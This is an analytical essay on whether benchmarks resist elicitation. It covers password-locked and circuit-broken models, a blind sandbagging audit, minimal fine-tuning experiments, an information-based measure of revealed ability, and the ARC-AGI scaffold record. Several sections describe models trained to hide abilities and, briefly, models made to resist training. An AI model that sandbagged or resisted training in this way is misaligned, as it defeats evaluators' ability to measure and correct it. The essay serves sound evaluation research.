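Both training collections leave out the cases most useful for judging whether a benchmark resists fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues kept a session only if the small model had closed more than half the gap between its base and official versions. Gao and colleagues dropped datasets on which Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini both scored below 20%, since those gave no useful signal. They then discarded every session in which training produced no measurable improvement.

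Both rules make sense for teaching an agent, but they also mean that the published data would omit any benchmark on which every attempt failed. Gao and colleagues report that their collection contains many difficult mathematics tasks, but that training on these rarely produced an improvement, so few of the sessions were kept. The 35-billion-parameter agent they trained recovered none of the gap on AIME in the shorter test.

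Hard mathematics is the best candidate for real resistance to fine-tuning in these experiments, at least for small models and a few hours of training. The official versions of the same models average 29% on AIME, so some kind of further training does work. Nobody knows how many of these problems the base models could solve under the best possible elicitation, so it is much less clear whether they lack the mathematics or the agents haven't found a good way to bring it out.

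## Tests on models with a known hidden ability

To test whether an elicitation method can bring out a hidden ability, researchers measure an ability in a model, train the model to hide it, and then try to recover it with the method. If the method fails on such a model, its failure on a benchmark is poor evidence that an ability is absent.

### Password-locked models

The design comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tested elicitation methods without the password, and used the password to measure how much ability the model was hiding. If a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the 10% to 46% has recovered 90% of the hidden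 ability.

The main experiments used open models with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a full solution is harder to memorize and more informative than the letter of the right answer, which carries at most two bits of information when there are four options.

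The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem affects any test that trains a model on mediocre answers and finds that its score levels off.

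Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism, but it did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that hardly ever found a solution, so training had few correct answers to reward. This may also partly explain why training has helped so little on AIME, where the small base models started at 1.7%.

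### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used ordinary password-locked models, and also models whose hidden ability they made harder to recover with a technique called circuit breaking. This technique trains a model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses similar models.

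Hofstätter and colleagues tried few-shot prompting, prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), fine-tuning, and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. They tested these methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

On WMDP, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and combining techniques helped, but activation steering didn't work. On APPS, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. One fine-tuning method that worked was anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests and doesn't need good solutions to the programming problems.

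An evaluator limited to prompting would therefore have found the hidden ability on the multiple-choice test but wrongly reported that the circuit-broken models couldn't program. One possible reason is that a prompt only has to change a single letter on WMDP, while on a programming task it has to get the model to write an entire program correctly. If so, a failure of prompting is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the task requires a long answer.

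### A blind test

In practice, evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and asked it to work out which were deliberately underperforming. Two were, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The team first spent up to 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. It then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train, and classified two correctly. Yet training on a single correct demonstration had fully restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. That doesn't matter when testing a resistance claim.

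Training worked only when the demonstration came from the task on which the model was underperforming. Anti-refusal training failed, although it worked in *The Elicitation Game*. In the 2024 study, training on one locked subject often restored others, even ones with a different password, but training on subjects that had never been locked did little. A tester should therefore train on questions as close to the benchmark's as possible without using the held-out ones.

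### One training example

Some models without a planted block also improve a lot after very little training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

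The model can't have learned much mathematics from the problem, because before training it already gave the correct answer (the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7) in 58% of its attempts. But training on the problem raised accuracy in every area of MATH500, including geometry and number theory, even though the answer key incorrectly listed 12.8.

Much of the gain seems to come from fixing the format of the answers. When the researchers rewarded the model for varied output instead of correct answers, it still reached 63.4%. So about 27 of the 38 points gained required no information about which answers were correct. The remaining 11 points, roughly, are better evidence of hidden reasoning ability, though the researchers reported the best of many saved versions, chosen by their scores on the test questions.

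The phrase "one example" also makes the training sound smaller than it was. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times per training step, and about 1.9 million times in total before it reached its best score. Someone who stopped after an hour because there was only one example could have missed part of the gain.

The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the same problem and only to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

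Wang and Heckel's test-time training also begins with one worked question. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Training a handful of numbers

Researchers can also limit what training teaches a model by limiting how much of the model it can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed except for an adjustment controlled by 13 trainable numbers. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to only 83%.

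At 16 bits each, those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to store a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability.

The size of the gain from those 26 bytes is less certain. In another set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used a baseline from earlier work, in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training. Training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from compensating for a worse set-up. The average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

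Llama models needed more trainable parameters than Qwen models to do well on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, which would make the Qwen results a poor guide to other models.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how much performance improves when only a small number of parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the total in a model with billions.

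Small amounts of training may work better on larger models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1 substantially improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

If a little information produces a large gain, the training probably revealed an ability that was already there. If the gain requires a lot of information, the training probably taught something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

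EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

where n is the number of training examples and ℓᵢ is the model's prediction loss on example i just before it trains on that example. L is the average loss of the final model on new examples. In bits, the loss shows how surprised the model is by the right answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per question, train on 100 questions and finish at 0.5. One reaches 0.5 after five questions and stays there, so its EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, so its average loss during training is 1.25 bits and its EDL is 100 × 0.75 = 75 bits. They end up equally good, but the second had to absorb ten times as much information, so the first probably had most of the ability already.

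Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows when training reveals an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one. In one experiment they describe, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several model families and kinds of task, also finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one.

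Learning a format can distort the measurement, because it produces a quick early improvement mostly unrelated to the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer. EDL also depends on the training method. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly apply to the one-example experiments.

There may not be a sharp line between revealing an ability and teaching it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform well on a task. After a model's initial training, strong performance was often possible but could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later training that developers give a model before release, less than a kilobyte was enough to reach the same ability.

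The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching it matters for misuse mainly when resources are limited, since someone with little data or computing power may be able to do only the first.

### Planted and natural blocks

A planted block may be easier to remove than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of their models to be good at the task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. They also found that training locked models on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the models anything, so almost any training would probably weaken some of the locks.

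They tested this concern with small models that learned a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had learned the task before being locked. The number of examples was still small, but the models had only 18 million parameters, and the task was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers.

An ability that was hidden deliberately can also be harder to elicit than one a model fails to show for ordinary reasons. Circuit breaking is meant to withstand elicitation, whereas a base model that gives its answers in the wrong format has no such protection. Activation steering might therefore work on some ordinary models even though it failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

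When a model's ability has been deliberately blocked, a training recipe's failure to restore it is easier to draw conclusions from than a success. Success rules out a broken training program and some other basic faults, but the recipe could still miss an ability that is hard to reach for a different reason.

The check is also hardest to run on benchmarks where every available model scores near zero, which is where it would be most useful. A tester can only hide an ability that some model has, so the tester would have to use an easier version of the task, and a method that works on that version may not work on the original.

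Passing every such check doesn't guarantee that a method will find the most a model can do. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can make some models resist training.

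## The record of the ARC-AGI benchmarks

People have been trying to raise ARC-AGI scores since 2019, with prize money for outsiders and a public leaderboard for the large AI companies. Nobody designed these efforts as an experiment, so models, scaffolds and rules often changed at the same time. But they involved far more people than a benchmark developer's typical check, and the hidden test sets show which gains carried over to unseen tasks.

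ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Every puzzle follows a different rule. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player presses keys or clicks on cells and has to discover the controls and the goal by playing.

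*ARC Prize 2025*, a paper by the benchmarks' developers, says the defining feature of the grid puzzles is that "it should not be possible to prepare for any of the tasks in ..." That may be achievable for a single puzzle, but people found several ways to prepare for this type of puzzle.

### Preparing for the grid puzzles

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this approach dominated for the next three years, and language models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on the puzzles. So for a long time, training ever larger models on more text was not enough to do well on the benchmark.

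ARC-AGI-1 resisted scaffolds less well. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the password-locked models, had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. He reached 43.0% on the benchmark's semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to AI companies' servers when testing their models. The contests use fully private puzzles. Six months later, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% by having a model write programs, keep the best and revise them. Greenblatt's run cost $40,000 and Berman's cost $2,900.

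Training worked about as well. In test-time training, a system fine-tunes its model on a new puzzle's solved examples just before answering it. This method reached 53.5% on the private set in the 2024 contest. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, solves 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles even though it starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve.

None of these results comes with a controlled baseline, but a more recent experiment does. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran one open model, DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode off, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles in four ways:

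| Set-up | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Asked for the answer directly | 15.5% |
| Asked to reason in a set structure | 30.0% |
| Several agents describe the pattern, and another writes a program | 57.5% |
| The same, with fresh descriptions when the program fails | 67.25% |

Each puzzle includes solved examples, so the scaffold can detect a failing program by running it on them. Most exam-style benchmarks don't provide such feedback, which may be one reason scaffolds help so much on ARC-AGI.

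Moghe and Chin did not test the scaffold on held-out puzzles, and they warn that it may do worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. DeepSeek's training data may also include some of the public puzzles. But all four set-ups used the same model, so memorized answers alone can't easily explain a 52-point gain.

### Hidden puzzles as a check on overfitting

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles and separate public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each. In late 2025, ARC Prize verified that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

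*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 together. It produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some from a text version of the grids, some from an image and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates' reasoning and vote for the best two answers. Land found that choosing the most common answer instead did worse, because on the hardest puzzles that answer was often wrong.

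Land used ARC-AGI-2's public training puzzles to design the system, then tuned its settings on the 120 public evaluation puzzles. He measured its score on those at 76.1%. ARC Prize measured 72.9% on the semi-private set, which he had never seen. If he had only fitted the system to the public puzzles, the second score should have been much lower. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time had 54.2%, so most of the improvement evidently carried over to new puzzles.

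The gap of 3.2 points is harder to interpret. In the official run, the privacy settings that protect the hidden puzzles also stopped GPT-5.2 from running its code and correcting it, and OpenAI's service was unstable. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weaker set-up. The two sets are also small. If the system's true score were 75% on both, the difference between two sets of 120 puzzles would have a standard error of roughly

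√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/120) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

so the check could detect severe overfitting but not a few points of it.

Land also reports 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and calls this a fully blind test. That description is slightly too strong, because ARC-AGI-2's training set includes puzzles imported from ARC-AGI-1, though the semi-private puzzles were new to him.

Single models soon overtook his system. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private set in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The contest scores rose even faster. The winning team in 2025 scored 24% on the private set with a 4-billion-parameter model, using artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026), says that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. If those figures are right, preparing for this type of puzzle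 works very well even when the test puzzles are hidden.

### The defenses in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize thinks AI companies have prepared for the puzzles too, intentionally or not. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, potentially millions of times. It then needs much less ability to adapt to solve a hidden puzzle, because it has probably trained on a similar one.

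ARC Prize's evidence is that Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' color code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of ARC-AGI. This suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training. But the color code is public, so a model could know it without having practiced on invented puzzles. The evidence also doesn't show how much familiarity with the material raised the score.

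ARC-AGI-3 has several defenses against such preparation. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, of which 55 are semi-private. The developers made the private games unlike the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics. They also treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The official leaderboard was to use no scaffold, and every model got the same short prompt, which said that it was playing a game and should try to win.

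The developers distinguish two kinds of overfitting. One, task-specific overfitting, means building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. The developers released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves, to show how little such a score means.

Domain-specific overfitting means building a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on thousands of invented games or putting helpful strategies in the scaffold. Such a system might do well on hidden games too, but the benchmark's developers don't want to count its results.

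The definition is broad enough to cover even the choice of which tools to give the model, if a person makes that choice with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. Almost any scaffold that someone has refined by testing it on the benchmark would qualify, including one that would work just as well on other tasks.

So ARC Prize has never claimed that scaffolds can't raise the scores, only that the gains don't carry over or shouldn't count.

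### Scaffolds on the public games

The developers' evidence on whether scaffolds carry over from one game to another is their own test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold from Duke University. With the scaffold, the model scored 97.1% on TR87 and 0% on BP35, so results on a few public games are a poor basis for inferring a score on hidden ones. The test can't show that general scaffolds don't help, because it covers only two reported games, chosen for their contrast.

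An entry on the community leaderboard is more favorable to the scaffold. It lists an agent by the same Duke researchers at 50.2% on the whole public set. The score is self-reported, but the agent seems to be the same scaffold. The entry is dated 12 days before the benchmark's release, and the agent's builders had seen only three of the 25 games. Even if the agent scored 100% on those three, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22.

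On the day of the release, *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the AI company Symbolica, reported an unverified score of 36.08% on the public set, also with Claude Opus 4.6. Symbolica gave the same model's baseline as about 0.2%. Its scaffold uses a coordinator that never plays but sends out other copies of the model to play and gets back short summaries, so it can keep an overall plan without filling up its memory.

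Symbolica's published scores for each game show no sign that its scaffold only worked on games its builders knew. ARC Prize's early testers had access to three games (LS20, FT09 and VC33), and Symbolica had worked on the benchmark before its release. Its scaffold averaged 34% on those three games and 36% on the other 22. This is only a rough check, because three games are too few for a reliable comparison and Symbolica could have made last-minute changes after seeing the rest.

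Symbolica's scaffold also scored 69% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35, its worst result. BP35 may have been a hard game for Opus 4.6, in which case the Duke scaffold's failure there is weak evidence of overfitting.

People soon argued about whether Symbolica's scaffold was built for the benchmark. In a forum discussion of the result, *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the builders' statement that the scaffold wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Critics said the published code contained a lot of information about the challenge. Another commenter called the ban on scaffolds arbitrary, saying that any use of tools requires one and that ARC Prize had never defined what was allowed.

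A coordinator with helpers is a general design, but prompts written for this benchmark can give a model hints that a human player doesn't get. Rerunning the scaffold without the hints would show how much they mattered. Symbolica's post doesn't report such a test or a score on hidden games.

ARC Prize ran two scaffolds of its own on the public set. One, built with as much human knowledge as possible, scored 95.3%. The other, OpenClaw, a general agent that ARC Prize adapted to play the games with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. In May 2026, this gap looked like good evidence that the human knowledge explained the high score.

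By July, self-reported scores on the public games had reached 99% or more for several agents. In most of these agents, the model wrote a program to simulate the game, checked it against the moves and results so far, and used it to plan. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* then reported nearly the same result for Claude Opus 5 with a command line, text search and a few files. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

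Strands Agents credits the result to its ordinary developer software, which is only partly true, because its tools and instructions follow earlier research on ARC-AGI-3. It also compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 70 points.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

The clearest evidence on hidden games comes from a scaffold that contains no knowledge of the games. OpenAI had already tried the idea on the public games in July 2026, when two changes to GPT-5.6 Sol's memory raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

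In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. It calls its own software the Standard harness, and the version with OpenAI's memory features the Provider Adapter. These are the scores, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
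| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also returns the model's private reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The adapter raised the best score by 37 points and the score at low effort by 80 points. It also made every run cheaper, presumably because the model repeated less work.

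Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences. With the Standard scaffold, low effort gave the worst score, well below the score with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and each figure comes from a single run. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard scaffold keeps.

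*ARC-AGI-3* concluded from the Duke test that the format in which models play the games wasn't holding them back. That conclusion now looks wrong, because the "no scaffold" condition was itself software with its own rules about memory, and those rules kept Astra's score at least a third below what it could have been.

Some press coverage added to the confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score is from the adapter and Sol's is from the Standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimization, and describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. Prompt optimization is a poor description of the adapter's better memory, and TNW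 notes that any developer can use these features of OpenAI's service.

ARC Prize now reports results from both scaffolds because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard scaffold shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard scaffold.

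This was a reasonable change and a considerable concession. The Astra result shows that scaffolds can raise scores on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that tricks for particular games may not help on others. ARC Prize can still decline to count human preparation, though it no longer applies that rule to general memory features.

### Specialized systems on hidden games

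In the ARC-AGI-3 contests, people build systems specifically for the benchmark but cannot see the test games. The winning system in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network trained to predict which actions would change the screen, and mostly explored until it came across a solution.

By June 2026, the leading entries in the main contest used open language models with around 30 billion parameters. Tufa Labs placed first with a scaffold that, like the Duke scaffold, lets the model write and run Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The third-place entrant had built extra components for comparing possible moves, but his best run had them all switched off.

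These reports support ARC Prize's suspicion of hand-made tricks, which often didn't help on hidden games, but they also show that a plain scaffold can carry over to them. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs went on to win the final contest with 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's score with the Standard scaffold, although the hidden games were different and the contest entry was built for the benchmark. It is unclear how much of the 72.56% came from the scaffold and how much from any training on similar games.

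### Comparing public and hidden scores

When an outsider submits a system for verification, ARC Prize compares the system's scores on the public and semi-private sets. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two are in "good agreement", which means within 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3.

The 3-point band for ARC-AGI-2 looks too narrow. The gap between a system's scores on the two kinds of puzzle has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a system that does equally well on both would stay within the band only about 40% of the time. Land's gap of 3.2 points would have failed, although ARC Prize may not have had this rule when it verified his score.

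The band for ARC-AGI-3 is more realistic. If a system's scores vary from game to game as much as Symbolica's did, the difference between its average scores on 25 public and 55 semi-private games has a standard error of nearly 8 points. If the two sets are also equally hard, about 95% of systems not tuned to the public games would fall within a band of 15 points.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how difficult the public games are compared with the others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as materially easier than the private set. ARC Prize's later policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so semi-private scores should be higher. Both could be true if the fully private games were much harder than the rest, but the policy doesn't explain the change. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private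 ones, which fits the first account better.

The direction of the gap between public and semi-private scores matters because the bands limit only its size. Suppose the semi-private games are easier, and a system not tuned to the public games should score 10 points higher on them. A system heavily tuned to the public games might instead score 14 points higher on the public set. It would be 24 points away from the expected result and still pass.

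The same problem affects how ARC Prize watches for leaks. According to its policy, a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have become known. This works if public scores are normally higher, but if semi-private scores are normally higher, a leak would widen the gap.

### Who checks the scores

ARC Prize is fairly independent of the companies whose models it tests. It takes donations from AI companies, but it discloses them, gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and doesn't let them delay results. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must withdraw from decisions about its models. The test software and replays of the ARC-AGI-3 runs are public. ARC Prize also published Astra's 62.7% on the same day as the 99.9%, though OpenAI would surely have preferred a different presentation.

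ARC Prize designs the ARC-AGI tasks, decides what counts as a fair scaffold, runs the hidden tests and publishes the results. Its verification of a score is good evidence that the system achieved it. But because ARC Prize also runs the benchmark, the verification isn't an independent test of whether the benchmark resists elicitation.

An academic panel of Todd Gureckis (New York University), Melanie Mitchell (Santa Fe Institute) and Vishal Misra (Columbia University) provides some outside oversight. The panel reviews the policy and the general approach but not every result. ARC Prize's board chooses which outside claims to verify and asks the panel for a second opinion when it thinks it needs one. The panel would therefore be unlikely to notice a badly run baseline, though it can object to a bad rule.

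The conditions for verification also limit who can challenge the benchmark. Outside submissions must be open source and cost at most $10,000 to run. The policy applies the same cost limit to ARC Prize's own tests of companies' models on semi-private tasks, but all of Astra's runs cost more. Under the policy, ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average, so a reader can't tell how much a score would change if ARC Prize repeated the test.

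The contests are more open than the board, since entrants can have their systems scored on hidden tasks without first persuading anyone to verify them. But entries have to run offline, so the contests can't show how much a new scaffold would add to a closed frontier model. An outsider who wants to measure that still needs ARC Prize to run the hidden games.
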